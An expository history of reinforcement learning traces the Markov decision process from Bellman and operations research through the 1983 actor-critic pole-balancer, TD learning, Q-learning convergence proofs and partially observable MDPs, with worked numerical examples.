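# How the Markov decision process became the standard formalism of reinforcement learning

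## What a Markov decision process is, and reinforcement learning before it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The model dates from the 1950s and comes from operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions such as how much stock to hold. It is now the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, without being told which action is right.

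The Markov decision process (MDP) and reinforcement learning have separate origins. Reinforcement learning grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the first experiments in AI, and most of its researchers worked without the MDP for about three decades, until they adopted it around 1989.

### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Because the process may run for ever, the model also needs a way to weigh rewards now against rewards later. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten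 steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The task is to find a policy that maximizes this sum from every state. Barto, Sutton and Watkins presented the problem to neural-network researchers in essentially these terms in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, using "payoff" for reward and "decision maker" for agent.

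"Markov" refers to the condition that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. To meet this condition, the modeler has to include enough information in the state. For a pole hinged on top of a cart, the pole's angle alone is not enough, since a pole two degrees off vertical may be falling or swinging back up. Adding the pole's angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity makes the state complete enough to predict the effect of a push. An agent whose sensors don't capture the full state needs an extension of the model, the partially observable MDP.

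Under the best policy, the values of the states satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. An agent that knows V needs to look only one step ahead to act well over the long run.

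A process with two states, A and B, is enough to show the equation at work. In A the agent can wait, which pays 1 and leaves it in A, or invest, which pays 0 and takes it to B with probability 0.8; otherwise it stays in A. State B pays 3 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, and waiting in A for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent invests until it succeeds, the value V of state A must satisfy

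V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × V)

which gives V = 21.6 / 0.82, or about 26.3. Waiting one step and investing afterwards comes to 1 + 0.9 × 26.3, about 24.7, so the agent should invest at once. The answer depends on the discount factor. Below about 0.38 the payments from B arrive too late to matter much, and waiting becomes the better policy.

Dynamic programming is the family of methods that compute such values, and the best policy, from Bellman equations. The applied mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the term in 1953. According to the blog post *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), Bellman presented the MDP itself in 1957 and Ronald Howard devised policy iteration in 1960. Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching, in each state, to the action that is best given those values. Suppose the policy in the example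 starts as "always wait". State A is then worth 10 and B is worth 30. In A, investing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10) = 23.4, against 10 for waiting, so the policy there changes to "invest". The value of A rises to 26.3, and the method stops because no further switch improves the policy.

Every step of this calculation used the payoffs and the probability of 0.8, so an agent in state A without those numbers could not begin it. Barto and colleagues denied that dynamic programming is a learning method, because it requires complete knowledge of the task in advance. The number of states is a further obstacle, for which Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality". If each state is described by measurements with ten possible levels, four measurements give 10,000 states and ten measurements give ten billion. The simplest forms of dynamic programming keep a table entry for each state.

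### Learning by trial and error

Research on trial-and-error learning began with an agent that had no model of its surroundings. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where satisfaction followed it, and less likely to repeat one that discomfort followed. Andrew Barto, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, recounts in his memoir of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), that Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948. The machine would make random choices tentatively, cancel them after a pain stimulus and make them permanent after a pleasure stimulus. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reward.

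This line of research then nearly died out. Barto attributes this to many researchers believing they were studying trial and error when they had moved on to supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct output and the program reduces its error. A reward gives less information. It grades what the learner did, and whoever gives it need not know the right action, so the learner has to try alternatives and find out which earn more. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff blurred the distinction in 1960, when they described their error-correcting network as a boss seeking a better worker by "trial and error". Clark and Farley themselves turned to pattern classification within a year. Meanwhile, most of AI was moving toward symbolic reasoning and away from learning of any kind.

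Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was the notable exception. It learned by playing against itself, and it had to solve what Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem, which is working out which moves in a long series deserve credit for the final result. Samuel used a scoring formula to estimate how promising a board position was. The program searched ahead from the current position, scored the positions at the end of the search, and worked backward to a second score for the current position, assuming that each side would choose its best move. It then adjusted the formula so that its original score for the current position came closer to this "backed-up" score. An early position could therefore receive credit from a later one before the game ended. The program came to play better than Samuel, but never at the level of expert players. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the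 Methods of Temporal Differences*, identified the program as the earliest use of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects a prediction by comparing it with the prediction made one step later.

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers took a simpler route with BOXES, a program they described in 1968. The program had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Politis and Licata (1983) explain the procedure in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*. The program divides the possible positions and velocities of the cart and pole into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a "box" that holds one instruction, left or right, chosen at random at first. When the system enters a box, a clock starts and runs until the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of its track. The program then tries the opposite instruction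 in the boxes it has visited and keeps whichever instruction delayed failure longer. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps after 600 trials. BOXES learns only when it fails, so it improves more slowly as its failures become rarer.

Reinforcement learning revived because of a hypothesis about the brain. In 1972, A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that adjusts its connections to get more of a local analog of pleasure and less of a local analog of pain. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, began a project to judge whether the idea was new and worth pursuing. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. They concluded that AI had mostly neglected this kind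 of learning and that Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing. Sutton and Barto dedicated the draft second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2016), to Klopf's memory.

### The pole-balancing program of 1983

The best-known product of that project is the system that Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built for the same task as BOXES and described in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. It has two neuron-like parts. The actor, as it is now usually called, chooses the pushes, and the critic learns to predict failure. The only information about success they get from outside is a failure signal r, which is −1 when the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of the track, and 0 at all other times.

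A single time step runs as follows:

1. A decoder turns the four measurements of cart and pole into one active box, as in BOXES.
2. The actor holds a weight for each box. It adds random noise to the weight of the active box and pushes right if the total is zero or more, left if it is negative. The noise makes it try both actions.
3. The critic also holds a weight for each box, which serves as its prediction p. A strongly negative p means that failure is probably near.
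4. The critic combines the failure signal with the change in its own prediction to form an internal reward: r(t) + γp(t) − p(t − 1).
5. Both parts use the internal reward to adjust their weights. The boxes that were active most recently change most, because each carries a trace that fades with time. The actor's trace also records which way it pushed, so a positive internal reward makes the same push more likely in that box and a negative one makes it less likely.

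After a failure, the cart and pole return to their starting position and the traces reset to zero, but the system keeps its weights, so what it has learned carries over to the next trial.

Step 4 removes the weakness of BOXES. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a push moves the system from a box with prediction −0.2 to one with prediction −0.5. The pole has not fallen, so r is 0, but the internal reward is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.25, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the push. A push in the opposite direction, from −0.5 to −0.2, gives an internal reward of +0.32. The actor gets useful feedback at every step, long before the pole hits the limit. Credit passes back from later situations to earlier ones, much as it did in Samuel's program.

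Rosen and colleagues report that the 1983 system kept the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps before the end of its hundredth trial. They also reran the system with and without the critic. Over ten runs of 100 trials each, with trials stopped at 500,000 steps, the full system averaged 131,297 steps before failure. The actor alone, learning only from the failure signal, averaged 1,578, a difference of more than 80-fold that is unlikely to be due to chance.

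The exact counts are less reliable than the comparison. Politis and Licata wrote their own simulation in 1983 and confirmed that the system learns; in one typical run it passed 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. They also found an error in the Massachusetts group's program. After they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single sampling interval and the system could not learn, so they lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 meters. They thought a shorter sampling interval would also have worked. Geva and Sitte (1993), in *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment*, still found that most neural-network methods for such control tasks lacked any standardized measure of performance. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, ran the Massachusetts group's method on a physical pendulum,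 where it improved with practice.

The program drew people into the field. *A tutorial survey of reinforcement learning* places the real start of reinforcement learning research after the program's publication.

### Why the two traditions stayed apart

In hindsight, the critic's rule is close to a Bellman equation. The internal reward averages zero when each prediction equals the next reward plus the discounted next prediction, which is the condition that a fixed policy's values satisfy in an MDP. The program needs no transition probabilities, because the simulated cart supplies the next state each time. The boxes are only roughly states in the Markov sense, since two poles in the same box may be about to move into different boxes. But Barto and Sutton had come to the rule through Klopf and animal learning, and Barto remembers the link to dynamic programming as the most surprising connection.

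The connection might have surfaced in the 1950s, when Samuel and Bellman were both working on the idea of updating the estimate for one stage from the estimate for a later one. But Barto and colleagues in the field found no publication in which either man cites the other. Some sixty years after the events, Barto, himself a researcher in the field, guessed at two explanations. The connection may have been too obscure before later work brought it out. He thinks it more likely that early AI had too little contact with control engineering and operations research, and that checkers was remote from the problems that interested Bellman.

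Dynamic programming also looked unsuitable for learning. Its most common form works backward from the final stage of a problem, whereas an agent's experience runs forward. Nils Nilsson's 1971 AI textbook reflected the prevailing view that dynamic programming was just a recursive way to write breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper. Barto objects that this view leaves out how dynamic programming stores the result for each state and reuses it. Because results are stored, an agent can get the same effect by passing forward through the states many times and correcting its stored predictions as it goes.

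A few people had seen this connection before the pole-balancer existed. In 1977 Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for what the paper's title called "discrete-time Markov environments", and Sutton later counted its learning rule among the relatives of TD learning. That same year Paul Werbos proposed "heuristic dynamic programming", which Barto and colleagues credit as the first suggestion they knew of for TD-like algorithms in the setting of dynamic programming. AI researchers were unlikely to come across either paper, since Witten's was in *Information and Control* and Werbos's, on forecasting methods for global crises, was in a yearbook of general systems theory. Christopher Watkins then treated the connection extensively in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge.

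## Proofs that an agent can learn to act in an unknown decision process

Sutton gave the first convergence proof for TD learning in 1988, a year before Watkins' thesis. The proof covered only prediction, in which a learner observes a process and learns to predict its outcome without choosing actions.

### Predicting the outcome of a Markov chain

The simplest of Sutton's methods, TD(0), can keep a table with one prediction P(s) for each state s. When the process moves from s to s′, the learner makes the correction

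P(s) ← P(s) + α [ P(s′) − P(s) ]

where the step size α, a small positive number, sets how far the prediction moves. At the end of a run the actual outcome takes the place of P(s′). Sutton's general version computes each prediction from a list of numerical features of the state, multiplied by adjustable weights.

Sutton used a board game to show why correcting one guess with a later one can work better than waiting for the outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. In one game the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that waits for the outcome will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one. A TD learner will rate it as bad because it led to the bad position. This is the better estimate, since the win came from luck later in the game. The reasoning depends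 on the Markov condition. Sutton acknowledged that TD learning could do worse than waiting if the bad position always led to victory when reached from the unfamiliar one.

The convergence theorem applies to absorbing Markov chains, which have no actions to choose and in which every run eventually ends with probability 1. The outcomes must have finite expected values, and the states' feature vectors must be linearly independent, as they always are when a table holds a separate prediction for each state. The learner updates its weights after each complete run. Under these conditions, for any sufficiently small constant step size and any initial weights, the predictions of TD(0) converge in expected value to the true expected outcomes.

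The proof follows the average error from run to run. For a table, let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between nonterminal states, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the expected number of visits to each state in one run. The expected errors eₙ after n runs then obey

eₙ₊₁ = [ I − αD(I − T) ] eₙ

where I is the identity matrix. Sutton proved that, if α is small enough, repeated multiplication by the matrix in brackets shrinks any initial error to zero.

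Convergence in expected value is a weak guarantee. Dayan and Sejnowski (1994) illustrated this in *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1* with a series of independent draws from the same distribution. For example, if a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the expected score is 0.5 on every toss, but the scores themselves never settle. Predictions made with a constant step size likewise keep varying around the correct values, because each new run pushes them up or down. Sutton conjectured, but did not prove, that they would settle if the step size shrank on a suitable schedule.

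Sutton's 1988 paper did little to connect TD methods to the MDP. He remarked in passing that constructing a TD method resembles formulating a dynamic programming problem. In a footnote, he discussed Witten's 1977 sketch of a convergence proof for a learner that predicted discounted costs in a Markov decision problem. Sutton wrote that the proof was missing many steps and that the proposed theorem now appeared to be false.

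### An animal inside an unknown MDP

As a graduate student at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, Watkins tried to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children, failed, and left to work for the electronics company Philips. In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, he recalls that he attended a machine learning workshop in California in 1987 and, out of boredom, asked a speaker about animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some reprints, including the 1983 pole-balancing paper, which Watkins read repeatedly on the flight home. Its algorithm was simple and seemed unrelated to any other theory.

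Watkins looked for the missing theory in the Philips company library, which by his account was luckily a little out of date. There he found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, and learned from it what an MDP was. Their methods needed the whole MDP, so he asked whether a small animal living inside one could learn an optimal policy if it didn't know the MDP's structure and saw only one state at a time, and how much it would have to remember.

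Watkins wrote this account decades later, but he had already written about animals in the abstract of his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Behavioral ecologists could already use dynamic programming to calculate the best behavior for an animal. Watkins proposed the MDP as a general model of the choices an animal faces, but thought it implausible that animals perform the standard calculations. He therefore looked for other ways to organize the computation, ones an animal might manage with no model of its environment and only a short memory.

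In the version of the abstract in Cambridge's online repository, Watkins argues that it "does not follow" from the assumption of optimality that animals should learn optimal policies. The "not" is probably a copying error, because he goes on to concede in the same sentence that animals may not always follow such policies, which makes sense only if he thought they should learn them.

Barto happened to spend the spring of 1989 on sabbatical at Watkins' college. He commented on a draft of Watkins' thesis and became its external examiner.

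### The pole-balancer's critic as approximate dynamic programming

Later that year the new framework gave Barto and colleagues an explanation of what the critic in the 1983 program had been computing. Under a fixed policy π, the values satisfy a Bellman equation with no maximum in it:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

If the critic's current estimates are wrong, the two sides differ for some state, and the difference could serve to correct V(s). Calculating it requires the expected reward and the transition probabilities, which the critic lacks. Barto and colleagues replaced the expected reward with the reward r that the agent actually receives, and the sum over possible next states with the value of the one state s′ that it actually reaches. The error becomes

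r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the internal reward of the 1983 program, except that the program evaluated the new state with slightly newer weights. The difference is small if the weights change slowly. For a given set of estimates, the sampled error is correct on average, because the environment produces next states according to the true transition probabilities.

The paper also matched rewards to what psychologists call primary reinforcers, such as food, and learned values to secondary reinforcers, signals that become rewarding because they predict a primary one. Barto and colleagues compared the actor to the policy improvement step of dynamic programming. But their explanation of the critic assumed a fixed policy, and the actor in the pole-balancer changes its policy while the critic is still learning. They had shown why the design was reasonable, but had not proved that it finds the best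 policy.

### Q-learning

To find the best policy, an agent has to solve the Bellman optimality equation, which takes the maximum over actions of an expected value. This is hard to do from samples, because the agent needs an accurate expectation for every action to tell which is largest, and one observed transition gives only a rough estimate for one action.

Watkins avoided the obstacle by storing a value for each pair of state and action. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state is its largest Q value, so the optimality equation becomes

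Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

The maximum is now inside the expectation. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, relied on this fact in their own proof. Whatever Q values the agent currently holds, the quantity r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) from a single transition is an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. Q-learning moves the stored value part of the way toward that estimate:

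Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The agent can also read off its policy without a model, by taking the action with the largest Q value.

The process with states A and B shows how slowly the information travels. Let γ be 0.9, the step size be 0.5, and every value start at 0. The agent doesn't know the payoffs or the 0.8 chance that "invest" succeeds.

| Experience | Calculation | New value |
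|---|---|---|
| Invest in A, reach B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) | Q(A, invest) = 0 |
| One step in B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 0) | Q(B) = 1.5 |
| Another step in B | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 1.5) | Q(B) = 2.925 |
| Restart in A, invest, reach B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2.925) | Q(A, invest) ≈ 1.32 |

The agent learns nothing from its first investment, because investing yields no reward and leads to a state that the agent still values at 0. A second investment can pass part of B's value back to A only after B has gained some. If the agent now waits once in A, the value of waiting rises to about 1.09, so the agent already prefers investing, the right action, although the true values are about 26.3 for investing and 24.7 for waiting.

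### The convergence theorem of 1992

Watkins included a proof in the thesis, which he has since called a sketch. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to him that it did not establish convergence with probability 1. The paper that the two then wrote together supplied the missing proof. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, applies to an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The Q values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 if four conditions hold:

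- The agent keeps a separate table entry for every pair of state and action.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- For each pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The example shows why the agent has to keep trying every action. Suppose it waits on its first step in A. Its estimate for waiting rises to 0.5, while its estimate for investing is still 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will wait forever. Its estimate for waiting will climb toward 10, and it will never discover B. Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring infinitely many trials may seem strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer when outcomes are random.

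The condition on step sizes prevents two problems. If the step sizes had a finite sum, learning might stop before the values had moved far enough from their starting points. If they shrank too slowly, random outcomes would keep disturbing the values. With a constant step size of 0.5, as in the table, each successful investment would always pull a nearly correct value toward 27, and each failure would always pull it toward 23.7. A step size of 1/(n + 1) on the nth trial of an action satisfies both requirements.

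For the proof, Watkins and Dayan invented a card game called the action-replay process. Each experience goes on a card that records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. A bottom card holds the initial Q values. To take an action, the player finds the latest card with the same state and action, and tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward and moves to the recorded next state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and searches further down. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the initial Q value and the game ends.

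The four experiences in the table make a deck of four cards above the bottom one. To invest in A, the player looks at the fourth card and has a 0.5 chance of using it and moving to B with three cards left. B is worth 2.925 with those three cards, so the investment is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.925, or about 1.32. Otherwise the player falls back to the first card, which adds nothing because no rewards from B lie beneath it. The total equals the agent's current Q value. Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q values after n experiences are always the optimal values of the game played with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP, so its optimal values approach the real ones too.

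Dayan also noticed that TD(0) is the special case of Q-learning in which every state offers only one action. The convergence proof for Q-learning therefore also showed that TD(0), with predictions stored in a table, converges in the stronger sense that Sutton had conjectured.

### Stochastic approximation

The card game worked only for Q-learning. Jaakkola and colleagues connected Q-learning to stochastic approximation, a branch of statistics that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded in 1951 to solve equations from noisy measurements. They started from value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to the current values. With γ = 0.9, if the worst error in any state is 10, it is at most 9 after one round and at most 8.1 after two. Q-learning makes the same correction with a noisy sample in place of the exact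 expectation. Jaakkola and colleagues proved a general theorem that such a process converges with probability 1 if its average correction shrinks the worst error in this way, the variance of the noise is limited and the step sizes meet conditions like those above.

Their theorem covers both Q-learning and TD(λ). TD(λ) is a family of methods that, like the 1983 program, use fading traces to correct the predictions for earlier states as well. The parameter λ sets how fast the traces fade. The 1992 proof did not extend easily to these methods. Dayan and Sejnowski reached a similar result for TD(λ) using a different method.

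Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, developed the same connection independently. The classical theory of stochastic approximation did not apply, because its standard proofs use a smooth measure of the total error, such as the ordinary distance between two points, while dynamic programming with discounting is guaranteed to shrink only the largest single error. Tsitsiklis extended the theory and relaxed several conditions of the 1992 proof. Costs could be unbounded, as long as their variance was finite. The results also covered some problems without discounting, even if certain policies never reach a final state. The agent could use its past experience to decide what to try next, as most practical learners do, and several processors could share the work while using out-of-date values.

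*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) confirms that Q-learning and TD learning with linear features converge. Its proofs are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

### Slow learning and divergence

All these theorems describe what happens in the limit, but Dayan and Sejnowski warn that convergence is often too slow for real problems, especially when many variables describe the state. Watkins gives the example of a grid of 500 by 500 cells in which the agent acts at random a tenth of the time. Halfway through learning, value has spread only slowly outward from the target, and the agent habitually follows paths that are not the best. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides "half an algorithm" and that the other half is the control of exploration.

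The table is a more serious restriction. In a large problem, a program has to replace it with a function approximator, such as a neural network, in which many states share the same weights. According to Watkins and Dayan, the thesis had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

This can happen even with a single shared weight w. Suppose a program estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the state that always follows it as 2w. All rewards are zero and the run ends after the second state, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, a TD update at the first state adds 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w), or 0.08w, to the weight. The update is meant to bring the first estimate closer to the discounted second one, but it raises the second estimate by twice as much as the first. If the program updates only the first state, a weight that starts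 at 1 reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates. Each update at the second state multiplies the weight by 0.6, so the weight shrinks toward 0 if the program updates both states equally often. If it makes seven updates at the first state for every one at the second, the weight still grows without limit.

An agent's values can diverge even if it learns only from the states it visits while following the policy that those values recommend. This was an open question until *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* presented a simple artificial problem on which many algorithms diverge under that policy. However, Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular algorithms stay within a bounded region, although they may oscillate there forever. One of the two is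 V(0), the algorithm behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

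## Test problems: a random walk, hidden states and very large state spaces

The convergence theorems showed that a learner would eventually reach the right answer, but not whether TD learning would get close sooner than a simpler method, or whether the MDP was useful for problems that break its assumptions or are too large for a table. Researchers used worked examples and simulations to investigate both questions.

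### Sutton's random walk

The easiest test problem comes from the same 1988 paper as the first convergence proof. It has seven states in a row, A to G. Every walk starts at D, in the middle, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. For each of the five states in between, the learner must predict the chance that the walk will end at G. The true chances rise from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F.

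Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared TD(λ) at seven settings of λ. At λ = 1 the method makes the same changes as Widrow and Hoff's supervised rule, which moves every prediction toward the actual outcome. At λ = 0 the method is called TD(0).

In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was smallest at λ = 0 and largest at λ = 1, the supervised rule, even though no method fits the outcomes in the training set more closely than that rule. With only ten walks, a close fit also reproduces chance variation in the outcomes. Suppose that the walks in one set leave each state equally often in both directions, but that four of the ten visits to B belong to walks that end at G. The supervised rule estimates B's chance of ending at G as 0.4. TD(0) sets B's value halfway between A's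 value of 0 and C's value of 1/3, which gives the true value of 1/6. Sutton proved that TD(0), trained in this way, always converges to the predictions that would be exactly right if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, each learner saw its ten walks only once, with the best step size for its λ. The supervised rule again did worst, but the best λ was now near 0.3. TD(0) passes information back slowly. If the first walk runs D, E, F, G, TD(0) changes only the prediction for F, while a larger λ also changes the predictions for E and D.

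Sutton's learner always knew which state it was in, and the walk was Markov by construction. The experiment therefore shows that using the Markov condition helps when it holds.

### Hidden states and belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with the example of a robot in an office building that often doesn't know where it is. The robot has a map, but its moves sometimes overshoot and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If it chooses actions from its latest observation alone, it has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Acting on its most likely location is not enough either, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark first.

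Operations researchers had worked on this problem since the 1960s. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman credit the central results to K. J. Åström in 1965, Edward Sondik's 1971 dissertation and a 1973 paper by Richard Smallwood and Sondik. The three AI researchers also thank colleagues for introducing them to the model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP).

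A POMDP consists of six parts, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O). The first four are the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent sees only o. To make up for this, it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state, and updates it after each step:

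b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action has taken the agent to s′, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more relative weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. It moves east and does not see the goal.

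| Cell | Before the move | After the move, before looking | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

For example, the agent could have reached cell 2 only from cell 1, so the second figure for cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.333. The agent then rules out the goal and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667. If it moves east again and still sees no goal, its belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), and it is now fairly sure it is at the east end.

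Åström's result was that beliefs satisfy the Markov condition even though observations do not. The current belief already contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the current state. The probability of the next observation depends only on this belief and the chosen action, and together with them the observation fixes the next belief. A POMDP is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average over the states the agent might be in:

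ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

An agent in the belief MDP cannot gain reward through wishful thinking, because a correct model and real observations determine its beliefs. The best policy for the belief MDP is also the best policy for the original problem.

Hidden states are the most obvious objection to the MDP, and this construction handles them while keeping the Bellman equation. But even a corridor of four cells has infinitely many belief states, so the standard methods for finite MDPs no longer apply directly.

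### The tiger problem

The best-known example in the 1998 paper shows what an agent gains by reasoning about its uncertainty. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

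Opening a door without listening yields an average of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. If the agent hears one growl on the left, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door then yields

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

which is worse than paying 1 to listen again. A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door now yields about +6.7. A second growl on the right would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. The agent therefore needs to track only how many more growls it has heard on one side than on the other.

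Waiting for a lead of three instead of two would make the agent 99.5% sure and raise its average profit per door, after the cost of listening, from about 4.0 to 5.2. But the agent would open doors less often, so its average profit per step would fall from about 1.08 to 0.98. The optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, with discounted rewards, is to listen until one side leads by two. If listening is right only 65% of the time, each growl is much weaker evidence and the agent has to wait for a lead of five, which makes it about 96% sure.

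The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. With two steps left, it should listen first, however sure it is, because opening a door would move the tiger and the agent would have to take its last step without knowing where the tiger is.

The model treats listening like any other action. Listening is worth its penalty only because it changes the belief, and the Bellman equation over beliefs accounts for that change in the same way as it accounts for a move down a corridor.

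### The witness algorithm and the limits of exact solution

To find such policies, a program has to compute a value for every belief, but there are infinitely many beliefs, so the values can't be stored in a table. Smallwood and Sondik had solved this for problems with a fixed number of steps. A plan for t steps names a first action and, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. The value of a plan at a given belief is the average of its values in the individual states, weighted by the belief. With two states, a plan's value plotted against the belief is a straight line. In the tiger problem, let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step left, listening is worth −1 at every p and opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100. The two lines cross at p = 0.9. The best achievable value at each belief is the highest of the lines, so a finite list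 of plans is enough to give the best value at every belief.

The difficulty is the number of candidate plans. The three one-step plans in the tiger problem combine into 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans, and only five of these are best at some belief. In a problem with 15 observations and ten useful plans from the previous round, each first action would have 10¹⁵ candidate plans.

The witness algorithm avoids listing every possible plan. For each first action, it starts with a single good plan, then looks for a belief at which changing what a plan does after one particular observation would beat every plan collected so far. Such a belief is a "witness" that the collection is incomplete. The algorithm adds the best plan for that belief and searches again. Kaelbling and colleagues prove that the collection is complete when no single change of this kind helps at any belief. Littman (1994) had argued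 in *The Witness Algorithm* that the method was superior to its predecessors because its running time stays polynomial as long as the number of useful plans for each first action does. Earlier algorithms could take exponential time even then.

That number can grow exponentially. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Kaelbling and colleagues also cite a result that, unless NP = RP, no algorithm can complete each round in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the numbers of useful plans before and after the round. Few complexity theorists expect NP = RP to be true, because it would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

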